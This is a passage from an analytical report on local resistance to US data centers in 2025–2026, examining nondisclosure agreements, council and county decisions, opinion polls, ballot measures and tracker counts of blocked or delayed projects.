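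Some nondisclosure agreements require more than silence. One for a project in Bessemer, Alabama, required city officials to destroy records, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*. At first, Georgia law governed the agreement instead of Alabama law.

Secrecy doesn't always lead to a refusal. In Rosemount, Minnesota, officials spent more than a year calling a data center "Project Bigfoot" because an NDA kept them from naming Meta, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. The city approved the plan, and the data center was under construction by January 2025. Near Hermantown, also in Minnesota, secrecy about another project led a commissioner to propose that commissioners stop signing NDAs for large data centers. The commission quickly rejected the idea, News From The States reported. NDAs probably do more to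 turn existing worries into distrust of the council than to create opposition where residents would have welcomed the project.

### Linn County writes rules and Google turns to Palo

Google approached Linn County, Iowa, in September 2025, before the county had any rules for data centers. The board of supervisors wrote an ordinance that set conditions for data centers but did not ban them, and passed it in February 2026. Supervisor Sami Scheetz said residents had raised the issue of water "over and over again", and that the county wanted to be sure it had the resources to supply companies that stood to make billions.

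Google then said it would build in Palo instead, by having the town annex the county site. Opponents believe Google expected a better deal there and that the idea came out of private discussions. Palo's mayor, Bryan Busch, denied that anyone was bullying or bypassing his town. Google may have had other reasons, such as town services, but it made the change after the county had written its rules. The case shows how a developer can avoid a county's ordinance without challenging it in court.

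Iowa had no statewide halt on data centers, so the decision passed from one local government to another. Linn County regulated how the land was used, but Palo could annex the land and remove it from the county's control. Local control therefore does not always stop data centers, since two local governments in the same county can want different things.

In June 2025, Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed 827 acres of ranch land without telling residents that Google was interested in it. According to The Frontier, the landowners had requested the annexation and the city had no legal duty to notify the neighbors. The city manager did not sign a nondisclosure agreement until October, so that agreement cannot explain the city's silence in June. Residents can limit what an annexation allows. After local opposition in Foristell, Missouri, the city changed a proposed annexation so that the land kept its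 agricultural zoning.

### Pauses in Nebraska and California, and a refusal to pause in Iowa

In May 2026, the commissioners of Otoe County, Nebraska, suspended permits for new data centers for up to a year. They wanted time to study data centers and update the county's rules on zoning, electricity and water. One resident, Jim Nemec, accepted the need for a study but worried that the county would seem unwelcoming to business. He told the commissioners, "Maybe we need to say 'yes' to a few things."

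Nebraska had no statewide halt and, in the national count from that month, no tax incentive specifically for data centers. In August, Governor Jim Pillen signed an order rescinding what Iowa Public Radio calls a package of data center tax incentives. Both accounts can be true if the package was a general business incentive that data centers could also claim. Pillen said the state could not pay for billion-dollar companies or accept projects that used up its natural resources. The state moved in the same direction as the county three months later, but it acted on taxes and left local governments to decide where data centers could be built.

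California's cities acted in larger numbers. From June to late October 2026, at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans passed or came up for consideration in the state. LAist's headline on the CalMatters report attributes this to state regulations that didn't "scale up fast enough". The total includes proposals as well as adopted measures, and a resolution may only state an opinion, so fewer than 26 places had halted anything. A slow legislature may have motivated the cities, but an older state law also gives them an easy way to act quickly, through the short, extendable pause that San Francisco was considering in September.

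Public demand for a moratorium doesn't guarantee that one will pass. In June 2026, the city council in Clinton, Iowa, heard from 52 speakers, almost all in favor of a moratorium. The council first voted 6-1 for an amended version that would have barred data centers for 120 days or until the city had zoning rules for them, whichever took longer. After a dispute about procedure and transparency, the motion to pass the moratorium on its first reading failed 5-2 (Johnson, 2026, *Majority of Clinton City Council vote down data center moratorium*).

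### Places that said yes

In May 2026 Google announced a $15 billion data center just outside New Florence, Missouri, a town of fewer than 700 people. The site is across Interstate 70 from an Amazon data center project that was already underway. The decisions were mostly up to the Montgomery County commissioners, who mainly used their power over taxes. They planned to waive 70 percent of Google's personal property tax, which covers equipment such as servers. Google would still owe the full tax on its land and buildings and would pay $10 million a year for 20 years, according to Quinn (2026), in *Google data center plan raises tax, transparency questions in rural Missouri*.

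Five local governments and school districts would each receive $500,000 of that a year. This would leave $7.5 million for the rest of the county, although Quinn's report gives $8 million. Amazon's deal is more generous to the company, waiving 75 to 95 percent of the tax on equipment from 2028 to 2052. Amazon would pay less than half of what it would otherwise owe.

Missouri lawmakers set aside $27.5 million in federal pandemic money for industrial sites in 2023, and Montgomery County received $5 million of it to prepare land along the interstate. Governor Kehoe attended the announcement. The state had passed no limits on data centers, but it had helped prepare land for two of them, so "lagging" describes only part of its policy.

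Supporters cited jobs and tax revenue. Kehoe expected more than 2,000 construction jobs for two to three years and about 200 permanent ones. The county's presiding commissioner, Ryan Poston, said many of his classmates had left to find work, and he liked Google's promise to recruit local high school students. State representative Jeff Myers thought most of his constituents would still commute east, but he valued the project mainly because the extra revenue could let schools and fire departments cut their taxes. State senator Mike Cierpiot, who has resisted further regulation, told the Missourian that the state gets little of the tax money from a data center but local governments and schools get a lot.

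Some residents asked why the county had never put the plan to a popular vote. "That's not how this works," Poston replied. County officials say residents have a voice through elections and public comment. But Google announced the project before the county's June 8 hearing on how much tax revenue the deal would bring in and give up.

St. Louis officials used a conditional use permit, the same kind that CRG had sought in St. Charles, to bargain over a data center at an old department store warehouse. The city's Board of Public Service unanimously granted the permit with conditions on noise, walkability, power and water, and the city also negotiated a community benefits agreement. Mayor Cara Spencer said that St. Louis already had 12 data centers and that local industries such as health care and finance needed them, according to the City of St. Louis.

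In spring 2026, the county commission in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance Stratos, a data center project covering 40,000 acres, more than twice the area of Manhattan. Officials went ahead despite protests, citing economic benefits and national security, according to The Regulatory Review. The project would draw up to 9 gigawatts, as much electricity as about 7.6 million average American homes. Residents tried to collect enough signatures to force a referendum, CommercialSearch reported in *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Utah had not adopted a statewide halt. Iron County, also in Utah, temporarily halted both data centers and large solar projects, according to Heatmap.

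### Opposite decisions under the same state law

The table groups the main cases by state. It lists the developer's withdrawal in St. Charles separately from the council's later permanent ban because different parties made the two decisions.

| Place | Who decided | Power used | What the state had done | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peculiar, Missouri | Board of Aldermen, 6-0 | Zoning | No limits on siting | Project refused, October 2024 | Iowa Public Radio |
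| St. Charles, Missouri | Developer | Withdrew its permit application | Rate law in 2025, no limits on siting | Project dropped, August 2025 | KMOX |
| St. Charles, Missouri | City council, 7-1 | Permanent ban | Data center bills had just failed | Large data centers banned, May 2026 | Audacy |
| Festus, Missouri | City council, 6-2 | Ordinance setting terms for the project | Data center bills pending | Approved in March 2026, lawsuit pending | KRPS |
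| New Florence, Missouri | County commissioners | Tax abatement | Grant to prepare the site | Google project announced, May 2026 | Quinn |
| Palo, Iowa | Google and the town | Annexation | No statewide halt | Google plans to build there | Iowa Public Radio |
| Otoe County, Nebraska | County commissioners | Suspension of permits | No statewide halt | Pause of up to a year from May 2026 | Iowa Public Radio |
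| Box Elder County, Utah | County commission, unanimous | Vote to advance the project | No statewide halt | Project advanced, spring 2026 | The Regulatory Review |

Missouri's lack of siting rules allowed all of its local decisions, but it can't explain why St. Charles refused a data center and Montgomery County recruited two. The same is true of Utah, where Box Elder County advanced an enormous project and Iron County called a halt. Local conditions probably matter more. The St. Charles site was 600 feet from a house, and the city already had tax revenue from a casino. Montgomery County had spent two years preparing a site beside an interstate, and it badly wanted new revenue. With so few cases, other differences could matter just as much, including who held office when the developer arrived.

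## Opinion polls and ballot results

Polls and ballot measures both point to broad opposition to local data centers, although its size varies a lot with the question. They are better evidence of public opinion than council meetings because they include people who never attend. In Clinton, Iowa, the council heard from dozens of people who wanted a moratorium, but it couldn't tell from the meeting whether they represented the city or only its angriest residents.

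### How many people oppose a data center nearby

From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose building a data center for AI in their area. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent of respondents opposed it (48 percent strongly and 23 percent somewhat) and 27 percent favored it. Gallup words its question about local nuclear power plants the same way, and 53 percent opposed one. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

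An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from almost the same weeks found only 49 percent opposed to new data centers in their area, 22 points fewer than in Gallup's (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Most of the difference seems to come from the answer choices. Annenberg's respondents could say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and about 30 percent took no side. In Gallup's survey, only 3 percent had no opinion. Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed in the Annenberg survey and 72 percent in Gallup's.

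A January poll for the news outlet POLITICO got a very different result. Its pollster, Public First, asked 2,093 adults about a new data center within three miles of their home. Plautz and Marshall's *What do people know about data centers?* (2026) reported 37 percent in support and 28 percent opposed. Even excluding the undecided, only 43 percent were opposed. The early date may explain part of this, but Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found 52 percent of voters opposed to local construction a month earlier. POLITICO's figures were still the mildest in July, so something else about the poll, perhaps its sample or earlier questions, probably makes its results milder.

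Comparing each pollster's results only with its own earlier results avoids most of these problems, and all three pollsters that repeated a question found a steep rise in opposition. Change Research found 26 percent of voters opposed to local construction in March 2025 and 65 percent in April 2026. Annenberg's figure rose 12 points in four months, to 61 percent of 1,320 adults. POLITICO's rose from 28 to 41 percent between January and July, according to BTW Media. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults only once, using a question similar to Gallup's, and found 65 percent opposed.

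| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Place in the question | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those taking a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POLITICO, in Plautz and Marshall | January 16–19 | Within three miles of home | 28% | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Own area | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Own area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research | April | Local area | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
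| University of Virginia | June | Local area | 65% | Under 20% | At least 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Own area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| POLITICO, in BTW Media | July | Within three miles of home | 41% | 24% | 63% |

Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do. In March, 75 percent of Democrats, 74 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans were opposed, according to Gallup (2026). POLITICO's July poll found a wider gap, with 53 percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposing a nearby data center, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Harris voters had shifted 20 points against data centers since January, while support among Trump voters had fallen from 45 to 34 percent.

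When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18 percent each for water and energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) quotes Pew Research Center figures suggesting that many people are less sure of the effects. Thirty-nine percent of Americans thought data centers were bad for the environment, while 4 percent thought they were good for it. For home energy costs, 38 percent said bad and 6 percent good, and for quality of life nearby, 30 percent said bad and 6 percent good. In each case, more than half gave neither answer.

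General dislike of AI doesn't explain the rise in opposition to local data centers. That opposition jumped between spring and summer, while the share of Annenberg's respondents who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centers almost as often as people who never use it (60 and 64 percent). Views on AI may well help predict who opposes a data center, though, since Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports much stronger opposition among people who think AI is bad for society.

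### How the wording changes the answer

Voters are more likely to oppose a data center the closer it would be to their home. In April, 65 percent of voters polled by Change Research opposed construction in their local area, and 73 to 74 percent opposed it on property near their own home. People who already live close to a data center seem to mind less, though. In POLITICO's January poll, 53 percent of those within a mile of one would support another, compared with 31 percent of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that urban voters are used to data centers, but Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural respondents. Some of POLITICO's respondents may also have been wrong about living near a data center, since about a quarter didn't know what one was or described it wrongly.

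Support for a local data center falls quickly at the prospect of higher electricity bills. POLITICO asked people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support it if their own bill went up. With an increase of $25 a month, 39 percent would support it and 48 percent would oppose it. At $50, opposition reached almost 60 percent. Most people's limit was between $10 and $25.

Support among Harris voters also varied with the wording of the question. Half of respondents, including 49 percent of Harris voters, supported building more data centers across the country. When the question described a push by President Trump to build data centers to develop AI models, support among Harris voters fell to 28 percent. The second question added both Trump and AI models, so the drop can't be attributed to his name alone.

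Mentioning jobs doesn't seem to win most voters over to data centers. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) asked 2,585 registered voters in June whether local governments should be cautious about data centers or encourage them for the sake of jobs, tax revenue and the digital economy. Of these voters, 62 percent chose caution and 24 percent chose encouragement. Caution is an easy answer to give, however, and some who chose it might accept a data center after a careful review. Public First found that water use mattered more than permanent jobs when people chose which sort of data center they would build.

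Data centers that run on clean energy polled better. In a survey of 5,428 people around the start of February, voters supported them by a 25-point margin, according to Climate Power's *Polling Memo* (2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and the survey predates most of the rise in opposition to data centers.

In a small experiment described in the same memo, Climate Power showed respondents random pairs of politicians or institutions and asked which they trusted more to protect communities from data centers' effects. Respondents chose their governor in 66 percent of the pairs that included one, compared with 48 percent for Democrats in Congress and 44 percent for the Trump administration. Many voters would apparently be happy for their state to take charge.

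Opposing a data center is also different from wanting officials to stop it. In July, Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters for ARI, an advocacy group that works on AI policy. In one question, 24 percent chose to stop a project from being built, 58 percent chose the alternative offered, and the rest weren't sure, according to ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026). A "Data Center Bill of Rights", which would give residents a say in the process and affordable electricity, had 73 percent support. Few people would turn down rights described like that, so the 24 percent is the more useful figure. According to ARI (2026), 77 percent of voters worried about deals made without public input, and the same share worried about higher electricity bills.

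The University of Virginia researchers asked non-supporters what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million, though respondents had no reason to name a low figure. The researchers estimate that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Google agreed to pay a similar amount, $200 million over 20 years, in Montgomery County, Missouri, but most of that money goes to public bodies instead of residents.

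### Forty-six of 47 ballot measures

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures about data centers on November 3, 2026. Voters sided with limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The results of six earlier votes in 2026 also favored limits, bringing the year's total to 46 of 47 by mid-November.

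Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or objected to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters rejected 13 measures that would have helped the industry. Four were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, where a developer had proposed a $6 billion data center, and one would have allowed data centers on city land in Boulder City, Nevada.

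Other counts differ slightly. CNBC also counted 41 measures in ten states, but it described all of them as restrictions, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The firm Redbud Consulting counted 45, with one result in the industry's favor, as Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reported. Miklian counted 42 with no exception at all. Sorting the last count and Ballotpedia's by type shows where they part:

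| Type of measure, November 3 | Bonatesta (Ballotpedia) | Miklian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding restrictions, approved | 25 | 26 |
| Binding permissions or project terms, rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory restrictions, approved | 2 | 3 |
| Advisory support for development, rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Review rules for large projects in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected | 1 | Left out |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

Miklian included only questions specifically about data centers, so his count excludes Harwood's, which covered large industrial projects in general. He found measures in eight states, while Ballotpedia's list has nine even without North Dakota. He must have left out at least one more of Ballotpedia's measures and added at least three that Ballotpedia doesn't list. His abstract describes all 42 as data center proposals that voters rejected, but 29 were restrictions that voters approved. Ballotpedia's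 40 of 41 is the safest figure for November 3 because anyone can check each measure.

### What the industry won in Harwood and Clarksville

Voters in Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, North Dakota, rejected review rules for large projects by 325 to 105. The rules would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved such a project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). They would not have affected the 280 MW data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the rules as too expensive for a small city and said they weren't only about data centers.

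The measure's supporters blame its defeat on the campaign against it. The regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers, and Michael Swartz, who had pushed for the measure, said the rewritten ballot summary made it sound so burdensome that he might have voted no himself, according to the Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The summary alone probably doesn't explain a 3-to-1 margin. But the measure would have required extra paperwork for every large business, so voters who rejected it didn't necessarily want a second data center.

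The industry won two more votes on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a Serverfarm data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Opponents had gathered 425 signatures against each of two bond ordinances that the council passed in July. The votes concerned only the financing (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), and construction was already underway.

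Counting Clarksville, the data center industry had lost 46 of the year's 49 votes by early December. In the three it won, voters did not approve any data center that had yet to break ground. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote a week later on a ban on data centers of 25 MW or more.

### Port Washington's referendum and Ohio's petition

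Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an initiative on tax incremental districts by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In such a district, the city subsidizes a development by paying for roads, pipes and other costs, then recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings in. The city now needs voters' approval for any new district with a projected base value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million. A large data center would easily exceed the cost threshold, but so would many factories. A developer willing to pay for its own infrastructure could still build without a referendum.

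Opponents in Ohio tried to go much further by amending the state constitution to ban data centers above 25 MW. Attorney General Dave Yost cleared the petition on March 26, 2026, and the campaign, Ohio Residents for Responsible Development, had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or more than 4,200 a day. All 47 measures that Ballotpedia counted as decided by mid-November were local, so the amendment did not go to voters in 2026.

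*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW in November. The campaign had sought the same limit statewide. The article also cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. A statewide pause might therefore have passed, but the amendment was permanent, and voters could have objected to that.

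### Do the places that voted resemble the rest of the country?

Miklian's 42 questions went to voters in 39 places, about one local government in a thousand, and Ohio had 21 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures. Measures often reach the ballot because residents are angry enough to collect signatures. In Joplin, Missouri, where opposition was perhaps weaker, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, so the city never voted. By late September, 17 measures had advanced and ten had failed to advance, according to Data Center Watch.

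Some petitions failed for reasons unrelated to public opinion. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax deal was not open to a referendum. Voters also rejected some measures that officials had put on the ballot, including Boulder City's proposal to allow data centers.

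The places that voted don't look unusually hostile to data centers. In Miklian's data, support for the restrictive side ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent, with a median of 77.2. In national polls from spring and summer, roughly 70 to 80 percent of people who took a side were opposed, apart from POLITICO's lower figures. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted for Trump in 2024. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, almost 80 percent chose the restrictive side.

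Ballot results probably exaggerate the demand for outright bans. Voters can only accept or reject a proposed ban, and many of the 58 percent who preferred the alternative in ARI's poll might vote for a ban if it were the only protection available.

### Counting opposition groups and Reddit posts

Counts of opposition groups are weaker evidence than votes. Tilton's June figures include 474 Facebook groups, but each shows only that someone cared enough to start it. A group may have a dozen members or thousands, some of whom live elsewhere, and one project can produce several groups. The count also misses residents who organize through a church or a farm bureau. Data Center Watch also tracks new activist groups, but any such list will grow as its compilers search harder.

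Groups that work in several counties could spread restrictions by sharing draft ordinances and contacts. Miklian found 16 counties that adopted their first restriction within three months of another county where the same group was active, out of 430 first restrictions in his sample. His estimates point to some effect, but the true effect could be zero. Opposition also tends to start after a project is announced. Of 191 counties where the first project appeared in 2025 or 2026, only 31 had a documented citizen action by the month of the announcement.

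Koyama and colleagues searched Reddit for terms such as "data center" and "server farms" and kept 798 relevant posts, with 102,328 comments. Two engineers labeled 300 posts as for, against or neutral. The researchers then used DeepSeek v3.1, the language model that agreed best with the engineers, to label the rest. After correcting for chance, the model agreed with the engineers 83 percent as much as they agreed with each other.

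The model classified 31 percent of posts as opposing data centers, 12 percent as supporting them and 57 percent as neither. Opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as supporting ones, though a comment under an opposing post may well disagree with it. The most common theme among opposing posts was water and power use (43 percent), followed by secrecy and disputed approvals (34 percent), calls for a political halt (13 percent) and questions about who pays (8 percent).

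These themes match what Gallup's and ARI's respondents said, but the method helped produce the first one, resource use. The labeling rules counted any post that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposed, so that theme was bound to rank high. Posts that only reported the rejection of a data center also counted as opposed. The favorable label was even less reliable, because the researchers could use only 12 of the 96 posts to identify themes.

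Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users aren't a sample of the residents near a proposed site. Some posts concern Canada, Britain or Finland. The posts stop in January 2026, before most of the local restrictions. Those that drew the most attention were about national news, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. A council would learn more from a short survey of its own town than from these posts.

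### The claim that foreign propaganda drives the opposition

President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing". He has also accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, in remarks on Truth Social reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). PolitiFact checked the China claim in September, and experts consider it exaggerated, according to the headline in Data Center Watch's press list.

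That does not rule out some foreign activity. Foreign accounts could easily amplify an argument that already divides Americans, and Public First's finding that strong opposition is for now "uniquely American" would fit a campaign aimed at the United States. A simpler explanation is that the country has more than ten times as many data centers as any other.

Foreign propaganda seems unlikely to be the main cause. A campaign to turn Americans against AI should have made them more pessimistic about AI itself, but Annenberg found no such change while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. Residents of places like St. Charles and Peculiar had their own local complaints, about a flood-prone site, traffic, water rates and officials who wouldn't name the company.

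## Projects blocked, delayed, moved or built

Opposition to a data center does not always stop it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that resistance was a major obstacle to the industry's expansion. For that to be true, resistance would have to stop or seriously slow a large share of the data centers that companies would otherwise have built.

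Local resistance blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the tracker Data Center Watch cited by PYMNTS. That was the most projects in any quarter since the tracker began monitoring in 2023, and their value was five-sixths of the total for all of 2025.

### Who runs the tracker and what it counts

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm. Its staff follow activist groups, elected officials and social media so that clients can judge the political risks to large data center projects. It gives away summaries and a regular briefing but sells the full reports. The *Q2 2025 Update* cost $2,500. The summary in *Q1 2026* is free, but the price of the data on individual projects is available only on request.

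A firm that advises on political risk has a commercial reason to make that risk look large. Its figures may still be right, but few outsiders can check which 75 projects it counted or how many of them the developers had abandoned.

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, is easier to check because it describes projects one by one. The tracker counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted the original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. It reclassifies a blocked project as delayed if the developer revives it, but counts a similar proposal at a nearby site as a new project.

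By these definitions, opponents blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion worth over about two years, up to March 2025. Blocked projects made up 28 percent of the widely cited $64 billion total.

A few very large proposals make up most of both figures. The developer Tract accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion. It withdrew a project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. Three months later it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support. More than half of the delayed total is the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court.

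Some entries fit the definitions poorly. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and returned in February 2025 with a smaller building on the same site, using land that needed no rezoning. Under the tracker's rule, that is a delayed project, but the report lists it as blocked. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the planning commission put off a decision on a $3 billion data center in July 2024 and the county approved it in October, but the full $3 billion still counts as delayed.

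Data Center Watch has probably also missed some projects. Its first report covered 28 states and relied on public sources, so it would not include projects that developers dropped without any public record. The group also warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since utilities, regulation and the market affect the same projects.

### The totals since 2023

The tracker's figures grew quickly after that. Opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*. For the whole year, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both $156 billion and $152 billion, and Fortune reports at least 48 projects. The second quarter of 2026 was smaller than the record first quarter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

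Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion, which matches Data Center Watch's first total by coincidence.

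| Period | Projects | Stated value | What the value covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to March 2025 | 6 blocked, at least 6 delayed | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch, Fortune |
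| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped, by a different compiler | Johnson, McLaren |

From the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of projects on the list nearly quadrupled, while their total dollar value rose by a third. The average project shrank from $4.9 billion to $1.7 billion. Because two or three giant proposals can greatly change a quarter's dollar total, the number of projects is probably the better guide to the trend.

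The drop from 75 projects to 45 could mean that opposition had weakened, or that developers had started avoiding hostile towns. It could also reflect pauses adopted before anyone applied, as happened in many counties that summer, because these leave no project for the tracker to count. The number of blocked projects could therefore fall even as more places close to data centers.

Data Center Watch reported that in the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 66 percent of the projects that had drawn protests. A year later, blocked or delayed projects made up more than half of the large developments that the tracker had begun following that quarter. The tracker looks for disputes, so neither figure is a share of all proposed data centers.

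Other estimates for 2026 are much higher. On October 6, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) used public records and financial information to report that local opposition had cost developers far more than people had thought. Johnson's article gives Relae's total for withdrawn or stalled projects since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion. If so, Heatmap found nearly as much in nine months as Relae did in almost three years. They may have found different projects or valued them differently, but none of these dollar totals deserves much weight.

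### Why the totals are not lost investment

*Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) describes the whole second-quarter figure as blocked, although the tracker's total includes delays. The delayed share of the $68 billion is not public. Fortune counted 25 cancellations in 2025. If these are among the 48 projects disrupted that year, about half of the disrupted projects were cancelled. In the first quarter of 2026, there were more than 20 cancellations and 75 disrupted projects.

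Data center cancellations in 2025 removed at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. That is enough electricity for about 4 million homes. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie put all planned US data centers at 241 GW, with a third of that under active development, CIO Dive reported. The cancelled capacity equals about 2 percent of the planned total and 6 percent of the capacity under active development.

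A project's value is usually the developer's own figure, often announced before there is a customer or financing. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives several examples, including a 5 GW campus announced by a company called Energy Abundance, with the first 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no physical progress, and the company's website has little on it beyond a contact button. If a council had refused such a project, a tracker could have added its full announced value to the blocked total, even though the company might never have built it. Data Center Watch's total for 2025 also leaves out projects with no publicly disclosed value, which pushes the total down.

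It can also be hard to tell why a developer left. Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina, in early 2026. The company cited zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction, and residents had spent months protesting over water, air quality and costs (Rogelberg 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). The residents may well have caused the zoning changes. But a developer with financial or power supply problems could also blame local rules, and a tracker would record the withdrawal the same way.

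### Project values and construction spending

US data center investment is still growing. It reached $49.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from $40.4 billion a year earlier, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures in Egan (2026), *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*.

The $68 billion counts everything developers expect to spend on the projects over many years, while the official figure covers work done in one period on all projects under way. Comparing the two therefore can't establish that opponents stopped more than companies built in that quarter. A company that builds a $6 billion campus over five years, for example, spends an average of $300 million a quarter. Cancelling the campus removes that amount from each of twenty quarters, nearly all of them in the future. Spread over five years in the same way, the full $68 billion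 comes to $3.4 billion a quarter.

The official figure of $49.3 billion may be an annual rate, meaning what a year's spending would be if the quarter's pace continued. Egan describes it as the quarter's own spending, but the Bureau usually publishes investment at annual rates. If it is an annual rate, companies spent about $12 billion in those three months, though growth would still be 22 percent.

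The official figure probably also leaves out most of the equipment. According to Egan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest about $710 billion in 2026, nearly double what they spent in 2025. The simplest explanation for the large gap between the two figures is that the official one covers buildings, while the companies' figure includes the servers inside them. Announced project values may or may not include servers, depending on the developer.

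A fairer comparison is between disrupted projects and all planned projects. Industrial Info Resources, the market research firm that published Egan's article, was tracking 2,441 US data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, that were due to start construction between January 2026 and December 2028. Data Center Watch counted 120 disrupted projects worth $198 billion in the first half of 2026, equal to 5 percent of the planned projects and 8 percent of their value. At that pace, opposition would affect about 30 percent of the projects over three years. The real share would be lower, because many of those projects would only be delayed, some would be counted more than once, and developers keep announcing new ones. It could still be large enough for a company to change where and how it builds.

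Data center construction set a record in the first half of 2026, according to the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 GW, and Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most construction, even though Georgia also led the states in local moratorium activity. In October, Industrial Info Resources reported in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* that construction starts were still climbing despite delays and moratoriums.

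Some of CBRE's figures are evidence that local resistance harms the data center industry. Only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant, so a blocked data center would probably have found a tenant. CBRE also lists local approvals as a constraint on new sites, along with power and fiber-optic connections.

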